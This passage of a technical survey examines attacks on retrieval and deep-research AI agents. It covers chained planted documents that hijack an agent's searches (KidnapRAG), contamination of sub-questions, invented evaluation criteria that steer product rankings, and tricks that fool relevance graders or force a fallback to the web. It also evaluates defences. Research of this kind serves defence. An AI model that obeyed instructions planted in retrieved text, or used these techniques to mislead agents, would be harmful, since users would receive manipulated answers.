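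Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Grounding*, measured a related effect using only factual documents. They rewrote benchmark questions so that the correct answers changed, then added documents supporting the new answers to the collection that agents searched for the original questions. Across 12 pairings of model and benchmark, accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average and by up to 17.3. In every pairing, agents gave some of the answers to the rewritten questions. The effect was stronger when the distracting evidence appeared later or looked more like an answer. Because these figures measure final answers and not queries, they show that true text can make a system answer a different question, but not how much it changes the system's searches.

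### Leading the search away in stages

Choi and colleagues' KidnapRAG attack targets the agent's queries directly. The attacker can publish pages and watch the reasoning steps and queries that some services display, but has no access to the model, its standing instructions or the retriever. The attack uses three kinds of document. A bait document matches one of the agent's queries and directs the agent to search for something the attacker invented. Chain-link documents give the agent further queries and reasons to continue, and a final document instructs the model to give the attacker's chosen response.

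Only the attacker's first document, the bait, has to outrank genuine pages. If it leads the planner to search for the subject the attacker invented, that search finds only the attacker's pages, because nobody else has written about it. The later documents then trivially meet the retrieval condition, one of the two conditions that Zou and colleagues derived for a planted text.

Choi and colleagues tested two frameworks, ReAct with Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, and WebThinker with QwQ-32B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They drew 100 questions from each of three datasets whose questions require several searches, with corpora of 48,315 to 5.2 million documents. An attack succeeded if a fixed harmful response appeared in the final output. For comparison, they ran seven attacks in which each planted document works on its own. Every attack could plant five documents for each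 query the agent issued, and all used the same method to get them retrieved. The table gives KidnapRAG's success rate, followed by that of the best of the seven.

| Framework and model | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, Qwen2.5 | 39% vs 35% | 66% vs 61% | 54% vs 53% |
| ReAct, Llama-3.3 | 64% vs 16% | 78% vs 21% | 62% vs 18% |
| WebThinker, QwQ | 51% vs 4% | 57% vs 18% | 46% vs 8% |
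| WebThinker, DeepSeek-R1 | 23% vs 9% | 53% vs 7% | 39% vs 10% |

The sequence has a large advantage on three of the models and hardly any on Qwen2.5. On that model, an older injection technique called fake completion, which presents the user's task as already finished and then sets a new one, did nearly as well. The paper leaves fake completion out of its main comparison and reports the results for it only in an appendix. The advantage was statistically significant in nine of the twelve settings, and the three exceptions are all on Qwen2.5. KidnapRAG's figures are the best of five chain lengths in each setting, which makes it look somewhat more effective. On HotpotQA, Llama-3.3's rate ranged from 46% to 64% depending on the chain length.

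A second experiment gives better evidence that the planner's role matters. Choi and colleagues merged the three kinds of document into one, so the agent received the same content in a single passage instead of through successive searches. Attack success fell in all twelve settings, for example from 64% to 19% for Llama-3.3 on HotpotQA and from 51% to 6% for QwQ. Removing only the final document reduced attack success to zero, as expected, but accuracy stayed below its level without an attack. Qwen2.5 answered 68% of the HotpotQA questions correctly without an attack and 24% with the bait and chain-link documents alone. Accuracy fell from 75% to 18% for Llama-3.3, but only from 71% to 61% for QwQ. For Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.3, diverting the search was enough to ruin most answers, even though no document supplied the attacker's answer.

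Hiding the agent's reasoning and queries from users does not fully prevent the attack. Without that information, it still succeeded in 23% to 38% of trials on WebThinker, while the strongest comparison attacks reached at most 14%.

The study also applied three defences in every search round. The sandwich defence repeats the user's task after the retrieved text. Spotlighting marks outside text so that the model can distinguish it from its instructions. RAGDefender filters out passages that look poisoned. The success rates on HotpotQA were as follows.

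| Framework and model | No defence | Sandwich | Spotlighting | RAGDefender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, Qwen2.5 | 39% | 28% | 28% | 47% |
| ReAct, Llama-3.3 | 64% | 66% | 22% | 40% |
| WebThinker, QwQ | 51% | 18% | 17% | 10% |
| WebThinker, DeepSeek-R1 | 23% | 14% | 20% | 4% |

All three defences helped on WebThinker, but on ReAct the results depended on the model. Repeating the task made no difference to Llama-3.3, and filtering did not help Qwen2.5. The filter's effect also varied widely across question sets. With Llama-3.3, it cut attack success from 62% to 1% on 2WikiMultihopQA but only from 78% to 74% on MuSiQue. The comparison covers only attacked runs, so it doesn't show how the defences affect performance on ordinary questions.

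KidnapRAG's documents contain commands, so the attack works only if the model follows instructions found in search results. All four models tested date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer models might resist such commands. Choi and colleagues also assumed that the search service indexes the attacker's pages, and they did not test agents with a separate planner or a step that verifies results. The next two attacks do not need commands.

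### Contamination through sub-questions

A deep research agent divides a broad question into sub-questions, writes a short report on each, and can use those reports to generate another layer of sub-questions. *FORGE* (Pan, Zhang et al., 2026) tests whether planted documents can steer this division by argument alone. Each document contains an argument from an uncontroversial premise to one claim. Later documents cite earlier ones as established findings, so the set looks like independent sources that agree.

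One test question was about the current status of commercial nuclear fusion. The planted documents presented sonofusion, the disputed idea of producing fusion in collapsing bubbles, as the leading approach. The agent made sonofusion one of its sub-questions. A search on that sub-question matches the planted documents more closely than a search on fusion in general, so it returns more of them. Their claims then fill a section of the final report.

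The main tests used gpt-researcher, an open-source agent, with OpenAI's o4-mini for planning, GPT-4.1 for writing, and GPT-4o-mini for search and filtering. They covered 25 questions of five types, with up to five planted documents for each. In the web version, planted documents competed with real search results and displaced genuine pages if they ranked highly enough.

A report can repeat some of an attacker's story without adopting all of it, so Pan and colleagues use a graded measure, PRISM. They extract 30 claims from the report, and a language model decides whether each one matches a claim in the planted documents. Each claim $c$ has a weight $w(c)$, from 4 for a checkable fact to 8 for a statement that frames the whole topic. With $I(c)$ equal to 1 for a matching claim and 0 otherwise:

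$$\text{PRISM} = \frac{\sum_{c} I(c)\, w(c)}{\sum_{c} w(c)}$$

With five planted documents the average was 26.4%, roughly eight claims of average weight out of 30. The weights are a matter of judgement, but five other weightings gave the same trends. In a sample of 300 claims, human annotators agreed with about 95% of the model's matching decisions. Pan and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound because the setting favoured the attacker. At five documents, planted material made up 52.3% of what the agent retrieved, and the simulated ranking did not account for website authority or spam filters.

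Did the planted documents do their damage by changing the sub-questions, or simply by being present in large numbers? To separate the two, Pan and colleagues saved the lists of sub-questions from runs with one and with five planted documents. They then reran the research with each list held fixed and either one or five documents available to the search. The resulting PRISM scores were:

| Source of the sub-questions | One planted document in the search | Five planted documents in the search |
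|---|---|---|
| Run with one planted document | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Run with five planted documents | 22.8% | 29.5% |

With the sub-questions from the one-document run, adding four planted documents changed nothing, because few of the searches were on subjects the documents covered. Changing only the list of sub-questions raised the score by 8.7 points. The bottom-right cell repeats the conditions of the ordinary five-document test, which scored 26.4%, so a difference of about three points may be variation between runs. The 8.7-point effect is larger than that, but not by much for a test of 25 questions.

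Adding more layers of sub-questions did not increase the contamination. With three planted documents, PRISM stayed between 13% and 16% at every depth tested. However, shallow reports presented the attacker's view as a way of seeing the topic, while deeper ones presented it as mechanisms and measurements, which a reader would find harder to recognise as one side's opinion.

Pan and colleagues' defence, Root Query Anchoring, stores the user's original question and puts it back into the prompt when the agent generates sub-questions from what it has retrieved, and again when it extracts findings and proposes follow-ups. The planted documents can still enter the search results, but the planner's prompt includes the user's question each time it chooses a direction. On ten questions, this lowered PRISM from 38.5% to 18.3%. The best alternative, retrieving more documents to dilute the planted ones,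 reached 23.9%. Anchoring also lowered the scores of two other agents, from 15.9% to 6.6% on DeerFlow and from 7.5% to 4.0% on Perplexica, although scores on both varied greatly between questions.

Pan and colleagues found that a quality score for the reports rose from 0.50 to 0.62 with anchoring, but they measured it in attacked runs, where returning to the topic improves a report almost by definition. The experiment does not show whether the reminder makes an agent less willing to follow a useful lead when nobody is attacking it. The sandwich defence works similarly, and its failure with Llama-3.3 suggests that a reminder may do little when a model is obeying commands in the retrieved text. Anchoring also does not remove a planted page that is about the user's question.

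### Changing what counts as a good answer

After their literature review, Luo and colleagues present an attack of this last kind, which they call agenda seeding. The attacker plants pages that introduce a new criterion for judging products, chosen because the promoted product excels at it. The pages give no instructions and never claim that the product is the best.

In one example, a user wants to buy a portable power station. The attacker publishes a buying guide that agrees with mainstream reviews and does not mention the target, the product the attacker wants to sell. In one passage, the attacker writes that most reviews overlook the "Transient Load Stability Index", an invented measurement. Two more pages, on other websites, cover the index and present the target as far ahead of its rivals. An agent that reads the guide looks up the index, finds these pages, and may then rank the target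 first.

The test covered 20 product categories, each with five invented products scored on four ordinary criteria. The correct answer was the product that led on three criteria, and the attacker's target ranked third. A language model wrote 18 ordinary web pages for each category, and a sparse version kept only six of these for the category being tested. The agent began with three queries, then had two more rounds of two or three follow-up queries each. Luo and colleagues ran it on Qwen3.8-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. They did 3,520 runs in an offline sandbox across all the attacks, defences and variants, and each figure in this table comes from 100 runs.

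| Three planted pages containing | Target ranked first, full corpus | Target ranked first, sparse corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Direct promotion of the target | 0% | 6% |
| The same, plus an instruction to AI readers | 5% | 1% |
| An invented criterion | 16% | 28% |

Without an attack, the agent always chose the correct product. Agenda seeding reduced its accuracy to 80% on the full corpus and 64% on the sparse one. The agent read the promotional pages in every run and cited them in nearly all, but other sources contradicted them and it sided with the majority. No genuine page mentioned the invented measurement, so none contradicted it.

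FORGE's results fit this explanation. Among its five types of question, comparisons between methods were the most resistant, with a PRISM score of 14.2% against 35.1% for forecasts. FORGE's documents argued for a conclusion, which a structured comparison can test against other evidence, whereas agenda seeding changes the terms of the comparison. In the supplier question, it could do this by redefining "breach". A page that gives a plausible but invented standard for a confirmed breach could exclude Cedar's May incident without denying that it happened.

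On the sparse corpus, the attacker's target came first in 47.5% of runs with Qwen3.8-Flash, 30.0% with Kimi-K3 and 7.5% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. All of DeepSeek's reports included the invented criterion, but it seldom determined the ranking. A system can therefore research a planted subject and still judge its importance correctly.

The planner contributes to this attack but is not necessary for it. A follow-up query contained the name of the invented criterion in 72% of runs on the full corpus and 88% on the sparse one. But in 82% of runs on the sparse corpus, the agent had already retrieved a page about the criterion in the first round, before any planted text could influence a query. Limiting the agent to one round on the full corpus reduced the target's success from 12.5% to 6.2% with Qwen and DeepSeek, a difference too small to be significant with so few runs. A page about the criterion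 that matches the user's own question reaches the answering model through F8 even without F7.

In this simple setting, a single model wrote the corpus, the search engine matched keywords, and the products were invented, so the models had no prior knowledge of them. Luo and colleagues treat their results as evidence that the attack is feasible and of how defences fail, not as success rates for commercial systems.

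### Defences against an invented criterion

Luo and colleagues tested four defences against agenda seeding, using Qwen and DeepSeek on both corpora, with 160 runs for each percentage.

| Defence | Target first, under attack | Correct product first, under attack | Correct product first, no attack | Tokens per run, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 73.1% | 100% | 10,400 |
| Injection detection | 20.0% | 73.1% | 100% | 17,600 |
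| Query anchoring | 20.0% | 75.0% | 100% | 10,300 |
| Verification prompt | 8.8% | 66.2% | 86.2% | 10,700 |
| Provenance tagging | 15.0% | 78.1% | 100% | 10,500 |

Injection detection used a language model to check every new page for commands aimed at an AI. It removed every page that contained such commands and no others. It had no effect on agenda seeding, because those pages contained no commands, and it used 69% more tokens.

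The verification prompt instructed the agent to cross-check its sources and distrust criteria that only a few of them reported. It was the only defence that substantially weakened the attack, and with Kimi-K3 on the full corpus it cut the target's success rate from 30% to zero. Much of that protection came from the agent declining to answer. It named no best product in 22.5% of attacked runs and 12.5% of runs without an attack. The share of correct choices under attack also fell, so a user who needs a recommendation would have been worse off with this defence than without it.

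Provenance tagging, which Luo and colleagues designed, records what led the agent to make a search. Before each follow-up query, the system checks whether the query depends on a named concept, such as an acronym or a capitalised phrase, that only one website has mentioned. If so, it tags the pages that the query retrieves, and the tags stay with them while the agent takes notes and writes its report. The agent has instructions not to let a criterion decide the conclusion if only tagged pages support that criterion. The reasoning is that a search for an invented index will find pages about it, but their existence does not confirm that the index matters.

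This defence prevented 8 of the attack's 32 successes, caused no new ones, and had little downside. It wrongly tagged 3.8% of follow-up queries in runs without an attack. But it applied in only 21.2% of attacked runs, because the agent had often retrieved the criterion from more than one site before searching for it. When Luo and colleagues had the attacker place the criterion in buying guides on two websites, tagging lowered the target's success only from 18.8% to 17.5%. The number of websites is weak evidence that sources are independent, since one person can own several sites.

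### Why honest searches also leave the question behind

The failure of query anchoring in this experiment does not necessarily contradict FORGE, because the two studies used the name for different mechanisms. Pan and colleagues put the question back into the planner's prompt. Luo and colleagues built a filter that compares the embedding of each follow-up query with that of the original question and drops the query if the two are too far apart. They set the threshold so that about 90% of follow-up queries would pass when there was no attack.

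The filter dropped 39.2% of the queries about the invented criterion and 9.1% of ordinary ones. Planted queries were less similar to the question (a median of 0.42, against 0.60 for follow-ups in unattacked runs), but the two ranges overlapped heavily, so a stricter threshold would have discarded many more useful searches. Luo and colleagues did not test the prompt version against agenda seeding. It would probably work little better, since reminding a planner that the user wants a good power station gives it no reason to reject a new criterion for judging power stations.

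Distance from the original question is a poor signal because useful searches move away from it too. In the Sydney Opera House example, the query about Jørn Utzon's education need not contain the words "Sydney" or "opera". A similarity filter is most likely to reject this kind of query, whose key term comes from a document. Fixing the plan before the system reads any untrusted text would rule the query out entirely.

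Choi and colleagues' measurements support this. They scored, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far the agent's reasoning in each attacked run moved from its reasoning without an attack. On WebThinker, the average was 0.389 when the attack succeeded and 0.365 when it failed. A second score measured movement towards the attacker's answer relative to the correct one. It separated successful from failed attacks far better, at 0.314 and 0.039 respectively. Operators cannot compute this second score in practice because they would need to know both answers in advance.

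A more promising check would test whether a new term fills a gap in the original question. "Utzon" replaces "the architect" and "Cedar" replaces "which supplier", both of which the user left for the system to identify. The settlement in Alder's lawsuit fills no such gap, so a planner that had to link each query to part of the question could reject it. The invented index would still pass, because a user who asks for the best power station has not specified what "best" means, and people consult buying guides largely to learn which criteria matter.

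## Why a relevance grade is not a judgement of trust

In a pipeline with a grader, planted text reaches the planner only if the grader accepts it. This protects less than it appears to, because planted text can be relevant to the question. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, both the user's question and the planted buying guides were about power stations, so even a perfectly accurate relevance grader would have accepted the guides.

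### Four properties of a passage

A good grade means only that a passage was judged relevant to the query, though it is easy to read more into it. The grade does not show whether the passage's claims are true, whether it has an honest origin (the person or organisation it appears to come from really wrote it), or whether it is free of instructions telling a model what to do. None of these four properties implies another. Each invented passage below has exactly one of them, judged against the query about a breach at Cedar, the backup-storage supplier.

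| Passage | Relevant | True | Honest origin | Free of instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's imitation of Cedar's notice page, which denies the May breach and tells AI systems to stop searching | Yes | No | No | No |
| A page posing as the national weather service, with last Tuesday's correct rainfall and a command to recommend a brand of umbrella | No | Yes | No | No |
| A wiki note that the canteen manager wrote under her own name, with the wrong closing time and a request that AI assistants mention the lunch menu | No | No | Yes | No |
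| A kettle review by the manufacturer, posing as a customer, with a false boiling time | No | No | No | Yes |

The most harmful passages usually have several of the four properties. If an attacker changes the date of Cedar's breach in a genuine trade-press report, the page is still relevant, still on the real publisher's website and still free of instructions, but it is no longer true. An outdated wiki note fails in the same way without any attacker.

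Research on persuasion has long distinguished the credibility of a source from the credibility of its message. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), a study of how language models choose between conflicting sources, isolates the effect of the source by using conflicting facts that are equally plausible.

Yan and colleagues, who introduced CRAG, describe their evaluator as assessing "relevance and reliability", and they take one high score as a sign that the retrieved knowledge is more accurate. But the evaluator could not have learned to judge accuracy from its training data, because no label marked a passage as false or forged.

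### One high score decides for all ten

On F3, the grader reads text that a stranger may have written, often before any other model in the pipeline does. Mishra and colleagues point out that each further round of retrieval is another chance to encounter injected content. On F4, the grade determines what the system does next, so an attacker can benefit from influencing the grade alone, for example by preventing a second search.

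CRAG's rule, with its PopQA thresholds of 0.59 and −0.99, shows how much can depend on one passage. Suppose that a search returns ten passages, and that nine of them receive these scores:

−0.999, −0.998, −0.998, −0.997, −0.996, −0.995, −0.994, −0.993, −0.992

The tenth score then settles the verdict for the whole set.

| Tenth score | Average of all ten | Verdict | What the answering model receives |
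|---|---|---|---|
| −0.991 | −0.995 | Incorrect | Filtered web text |
| −0.400 | −0.936 | Ambiguous | Filtered text from both sources |
| 0.640 | −0.832 | Correct | Filtered text from the retrieved passages |

In the last row, nine of the ten passages score near the bottom of the relevance scale, but the verdict is still Correct because the rule uses only the highest score. The strip filter would then probably discard most of the text from those nine passages, and the answer would depend on the tenth alone.

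A planted passage can easily raise the maximum relevance grade, but it can lower that grade only by pushing the best genuine passage out of the top ten. An attacker who can publish new text but not edit existing text will therefore find it much easier to cause a wrong acceptance than a wrong rejection.

A wrong acceptance puts a bad passage into the answer and also cancels the web search that might have contradicted it. Accepting a wiki note that falsely cleared Cedar would do both. A wrong rejection discards good evidence, such as the contract with Cedar's start date, and sends the pipeline to sources that the operator did not choose. Raising the upper threshold makes wrong acceptances rarer, but it also sends more questions to the web.

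*LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2024) compared language models' relevance labels with those of trained human judges on 4,222 passages from web-search tests. With the shortest prompt, 92% of GPT-4's "not relevant" labels matched the judges', but only 56% of its "relevant" labels did. For the newer GPT-4o, the figures were 84% and 69%. Part of the gap arises because the judges labelled only a third of the passages relevant. Even so, a rule under which one acceptance outweighs nine rejections relies on the less dependable label.

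### What earns a high grade

In *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber and Lin (2025) tested whether unrelated text can get past a grader. They asked GPT-4o to grade passages from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant) for queries from two standard web-search test sets. Some were relevant passages with a random sentence from elsewhere inserted, and others were random passages with the query or its keywords added.

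| Passage that GPT-4o graded | Graded 3 | Graded 2 or 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant, with one unrelated sentence at the start | 53.2% | 97.9% |
| Relevant, with two unrelated sentences at the start | 55.7% | 99.0% |
| Relevant, with one unrelated sentence at the end | 30.6% | 96.1% |
| Relevant, about 200 words written by GPT-4o, with one unrelated sentence at the start | 100% | 100% |
| Random, with the query at the start one to three times | 0% | 0% |
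| Random, with the query's keywords at the start one to three times | 0% to 0.2% | 0.2% to 1.0% |

The 97.9% is not really a failure of grading, because the prompt defined a grade of 2 as a passage with some answer that may be "hidden amongst extraneous information", which describes a relevant passage with a stray sentence quite well. Only the 3s are clear mistakes, since the prompt reserved that grade for passages dedicated to the query. This makes the result more worrying for security, because even a grader that applied the scale correctly would accept these passages, and the stray sentence could just as well be an instruction or a false claim. The added sentence was also a sizeable part of the text, since the original passages averaged three and a half sentences.

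The content of the sentence made some difference. In a comparison matched for length, GPT-4o gave a grade of 3 to 63.1% of passages with a random sentence and 41.4% of passages with a potentially hateful one. It still gave a grade of 2 or 3 to 96.0% of the passages with a potentially hateful sentence.

GPT-4o's near-perfect record on query terms seems to conflict with two other studies. Alaofi and colleagues inserted the query into strings of 100 random words, and GPT-4 rated about 26% of them perfectly relevant under the shortest prompt. In *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) added the query to passages from a web-search test set and measured how often two open-weight models overrated them. Adding the query in English raised the rate from 22% to 27% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 26% to 38% for Qwen3-32B.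 The rate also rose with the query in each of seven other languages.

Most of the difference between 26% and zero comes from the model. Alaofi and colleagues also tested GPT-4o and found it highly resistant, especially to random words. GPT-4 made fewer such errors when the prompt asked for an explanation or a judgement of usefulness. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, found a similar spread among four small open models. When they placed the query in front of an irrelevant passage, Gemma-3-4B usually rated the passage perfectly relevant, while Mistral-7B and Qwen-3-8B mostly did not.

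The text around an inserted query also matters. Tamber and Lin put the query into passages drawn at random from millions, which were almost always about something else. Vo and colleagues, and Alaofi and colleagues in a second test, used passages that a search engine had returned for the query, which are harder to reject because they are already close to the subject. A grader in a real pipeline receives only passages of this second kind, so the zeros in the table understate its exposure. Tamber and Lin's own results support this. Putting the query in front of passages that GPT-4o had graded 2 raised 46.0% of them to a 3.

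A router cannot screen out wrong acceptances by acting only when the model is confident. Yu and colleagues found that their four models assigned about the same probability to their grades whether they accepted a passage rightly or wrongly. They also tried the reverse of keyword stuffing, adding a sentence that answered the query without using any of its words. Most models then gave the passage a 1 or 2 and rarely a 3. Repeating the question raised Gemma's grades more than answering it did.

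### Name matching in CRAG's evaluator

CRAG's evaluator is a small model trained only to score relevance, not a large language model of this kind. Yalavarthi examined it with SHAP, a method that splits a model's score into positive and negative contributions from each word of the input. He applied it to nine question-and-passage pairs, three for each verdict.

The evaluator seemed to check mainly whether the name in the question also appeared in the passage. When the question was about Henry Feilden's occupation and the passage was his Wikipedia article, "Henry" raised the score by 0.150 and "occupation" raised it by 0.109. When the passage was an article on mitochondria, "Henry" lowered the score by 0.280. The evaluator also rejected a correct passage when the question was who directed *Titanic*, with the first part of the film's name lowering the score by 0.459. Yalavarthi attributes this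 to film titles being rare in the training data.

Nine cases cannot establish a general rule, but his accuracy figures fit the same interpretation. In the version without outside search, tested on 1,385 PopQA questions, the pipeline answered 78.1% correctly after a Correct verdict, 19.3% after an Ambiguous one and 36.1% after an Incorrect one. The verdicts clearly carry some useful information. But the pipeline answered only 5.0% of the 40 questions about a person's religion correctly, although the most common verdict on them was Correct. The passages were apparently about the right person but did not mention the religion. On a set of school science questions, which seldom name anyone, 88.3% of the verdicts were Ambiguous.

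If the evaluator does match names, an attacker can get a high score with almost no effort, because any false page about Cedar will contain the word "Cedar". Tamber and Lin's tests of MonoT5-large also suggest that matching words can earn a high score. MonoT5-large is a re-ranker built on T5, like CRAG's evaluator, and has the same number of parameters. When they put the query three times at the start of a random passage, MonoT5-large ranked the passage above the hundred best results of a keyword search in 27.2% of trials. On a collection of scientific claims, a single copy of the query was enough in 85.2% of trials.

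### Tests on current models

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models resist at least one kind of manipulation much better. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) gave model judges pairs of answers and added a note to the wrong one claiming that it had already passed verification. The note reversed 2.3% of the verdicts that had been right without it for Claude Haiku 5.5, 2.3% for GPT-5.6 (1.1% with step-by-step reasoning) and 0.4% for Claude Opus 5.5, but 77.3% for the small model Qwen3.5-4B. Haiku's accuracy rose from 74.6% to 88.1%, probably because it treated the note as a warning sign.

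These judges compared answers, not retrieved passages, and were instructed to ignore any claims about grading. The same models did worse when the added text looked like evidence. Fake citations changed about 30% of verdicts for each conversational model Subramanian tested, including Opus 5.5. This matches the division between injected instructions and data-only manipulation. Current models are now good at discounting a note addressed to the grader, but they treat citations as a normal part of a good answer.

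None of these studies repeats the inserted-sentence test on a leading 2026 model. A better model might give fewer 3s, but it would still have to give most of the passages a 2 if it followed the scale.

### The case for graders

Graders were built to filter out noise, and they do that well. Besides the gain on PopQA, CRAG raised LLaMA-2's accuracy from 48.9% to 59.5% on true-or-false health claims and from 43.4% to 53.7% on school science questions. The benefit depends on how well the model can answer without retrieval. Yalavarthi measured a gain of only 0.4 points on the science questions with the newer Phi-3-mini. Graders also keep out spam and text planted for unrelated questions, so attackers have to write about the subject of the query.

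A relevance verdict is still not evidence that a text can be trusted. The accuracy gains were measured on collections with no planted texts, so they only show protection against irrelevant text. The PoisonedRAG attack used texts designed to be relevant, and it succeeded in at least 70% of trials against CRAG and Self-RAG. The designer is at fault if the router treats a text as safe to use because it is about Cedar.

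### Checking origin and tampering separately

One remedy is to leave the grader unchanged and add a check on the passage's source. In *AuthorityBench*, Yao, Zhang and Bi (2026) asked five language models to rank websites by authority and checked their rankings against a score based on how many important pages link to each site. The models usually did better when they had only the site's name. When they scored a whole list at once, adding a sample of the page's text lowered agreement with the link-based ranking from 74.4 to 63.1 out of 100 for Qwen3-32B and from 67.1 to 29.3 for Qwen3-8B. Fluent text apparently distracts the models from who published it. On 120 yes-or-no questions with a mix of well-known and obscure sources, choosing documents by authority gave more accurate answers than choosing them by relevance.

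A system can look up a source's trust score instead of having a model judge trust from the text. *From Questions to Trust Reports* (2026) describes a system for assessing news that uses a language model to judge relevance, then looks up each website's trust score in an existing dataset, so the wording of a page cannot change the score.

An authoritative website can still publish misleading information, and a score for the whole site won't reveal that an attacker has edited one page. Such a score is also useless for a company wiki, where every page has the same domain. There, the pipeline would need the edit history, which records who changed a page and when.

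Checking whether a passage is true is harder than checking where it came from. Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy RAG*, built an "evaluation agent" that looks for signs of tampering, such as override phrases and passages that contradict themselves or each other. It caught every inserted instruction, 53.3% of appended contradictions, 20% of subtle changes in wording and none of the swapped names or numbers. The 53.3% and 20% figures are rough, because there were only about 15 poisoned samples per type. The failure on swaps is easier to explain, because a swapped number leaves no trace in the text. Changing the date of Cedar's breach is a swap of this kind.

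Their agent also shows what can go wrong when a system merges its checks into one number. It computes a trust index

$$T = 0.4F + 0.35C + 0.25(1 - P)$$

where $F$ measures how well the documents support the generated answer, $C$ how well they agree with each other, and $P$ the probability of tampering. A result of at least 0.5 counts as trusted. Because of the weights, even certain tampering can lower $T$ by only 0.25. Giri and colleagues give an example in which $P$ is 0.9 and $T$ is still 0.59. They repaired this with a multiplier that shrinks $T$ when $P$ exceeds 0.7, which brings the example down to 0.43.

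The alternative is to let a strong tampering signal reject a passage by itself, whatever the other scores. On a mixture of the four attacks, the tampering detector alone caught 53.3% of the poisoned samples, while the combined index caught 40%. However, a fifth of the detector's alarms were false, whereas the index raised no false alarms. Accepting some false alarms to catch more poisoned samples is probably reasonable for a company deciding which supplier to keep, but it may not be for a service that answers millions of casual questions.

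### Changing the grader

Operators can also try to make the grader stricter. Tamber and Lin added an instruction never to give a 3 to a passage with unrelated content. Averaged over the positions and numbers of inserted sentences, the share of 3s on one test set fell from 42.5% to 9.8%. The share graded 2 or 3 fell only from 96.6% to 89.5%, so a router that accepts 2s would still accept almost as many passages. The grades also moved further from those of human judges.

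Vo and colleagues tested a filter in which a language model removes injected content from passages before grading. Injected English instructions raised GPT-OSS-20B's rate of overrating to 69%, and the filter reduced it to 25%, close to the rate for untouched passages. On-topic text that did not answer the query was harder to remove. Qwen3-32B still overrated 35% of passages injected with such text in English after filtering. The paper gives slightly different baseline rates in its text and its table, so differences of three or four points mean little.

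Restricting the grader to a fixed output format, such as a number or one of three labels, keeps hidden instructions off F4 but does not protect the choice of label. Subramanian tested 14 "decision models", which return only probabilities for fixed options. With the note claiming verification, five of them reversed between 0% and 4.7% of their correct verdicts, and the other nine reversed between 16.7% and 49.0%. The most vulnerable, Mercury-Decide, was among the most accurate on ordinary comparisons, so an operator who chose a grader by accuracy could easily pick a vulnerable one.

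Using a different model for grading than for answering has a clearer benefit, since an attacker's passage then has to work on both models. The grader's architecture also seems to matter. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, put instructions into documents that language models had to rank against each other. Larger models were generally more vulnerable, while the Flan-T5 models strongly resisted. Flan-T5 has an encoder-decoder design, in which one part of the network reads the whole input before another part writes the output. CRAG's evaluator has the same design, which suggests that it would also resist injected instructions, although Yin and colleagues did not test models that score one passage at a time, as CRAG's does.

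MonoT5 also belongs to this family, and repeated query terms fooled it easily but had almost no effect on GPT-4o. Pairing two such models would therefore cover some of each one's weaknesses, but not all of them. When Tamber and Lin gave the same manipulated passages to a retriever, MonoT5-large and GPT-4o, some passages succeeded against all three. A second model also wouldn't help against the trade-press report with the altered date, because both models would correctly grade it as relevant.

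## Correction by switching to a less trusted source

The altered trade-press report could mislead the supplier pipeline only because the wiki's page on Cedar had scored poorly, which sent the pipeline to the web. Flow F6 brings in outside pages after such a grade. When the operator's documents don't seem to answer the question, the fallback accepts less trusted sources. Strangers can then supply the answer, even if the operator would never let them write to the contracts index.

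A correction can switch to a less trusted source even without an attacker. Here, the grader correctly rejected the wiki's account-opening instructions and the router correctly searched elsewhere, but the answer then depended on the accuracy of a trade journal that nobody at the firm had vetted.

The CRAG algorithm that Yan and colleagues published also has no step that marks which sentences came from the corpus and which came from the web. After an Ambiguous verdict, it joins the filtered text from both sources and passes it to the answering model.

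### Who can cause a poor grade

In CRAG, Ambiguous and Incorrect verdicts both trigger a web search. An attacker can therefore force a search on PopQA just by keeping the best passage's score below 0.59, which is much easier than pushing all ten scores below −0.99.

Any employee who can edit the wiki can trigger the switch by deleting or rewording the one useful page, and a colleague tidying up can do so by accident. Someone who can only add pages has to displace the useful page from the results with new ones, while someone who has tampered with the retriever can suppress it directly.

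Some pipelines search the web when the answering model declines to answer, so an attacker can also trigger a search by causing a refusal. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran et al., 2024) studies "blocker" documents that do this. CRAG would not react to the refusal, because it grades the passages before the model answers. Some obvious blocker texts work poorly. A plain statement that all the material was private had no effect in tests with a single planted document, and texts that GPT-4 wrote for the purpose did much worse than injected instructions or the study's own optimised texts.

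An outsider may not need to cause a poor grade, because every corpus has gaps and many are easy to guess. For example, few company wikis record last month's security breaches at suppliers, so an outsider can publish a false page on that subject and wait for someone to ask about it.

### The comparison with protocol downgrades

Network security has a similar, well-studied problem. TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, has several versions, and a browser and a server agree on one when they connect. *What's in a Downgrade?* (Alashwali and Rasmussen, 2018) describes a downgrade attack as one in which someone on the network interferes with the messages so that the two sides use a weaker mode than they prefer and support.

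The POODLE attack exploits browsers that retry with an older version of the encryption protocol whenever a connection fails. The attacker drops the browser's opening message, which makes the browser fall back to SSL 3.0, an old version with a flaw that can expose login cookies. Many mail servers similarly "fail open", sending messages unencrypted if they cannot set up encryption for any reason. CRAG's router also ignores the reason for a failure, and turns to the web whether the corpus has a gap, the query is badly worded or a page has been sabotaged.

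Moeller and Langley (2015) point out in *TLS Fallback Signaling Cipher Suite Value (SCSV) for Preventing Protocol Downgrade Attacks* that ordinary network glitches can also trigger a downgrade. In their remedy, a standard that is now obsolete, the browser marks each retry as a fallback, so a server that supports a newer version can tell that the retry was unnecessary and refuse it.

The comparison doesn't extend to this remedy, which works because the server can identify the highest version it supports. No part of a retrieval pipeline can detect whether the corpus held an answer that the search missed. An operator can search the corpus again with different wording before allowing the fallback, but a second failure doesn't prove that the answer is absent.

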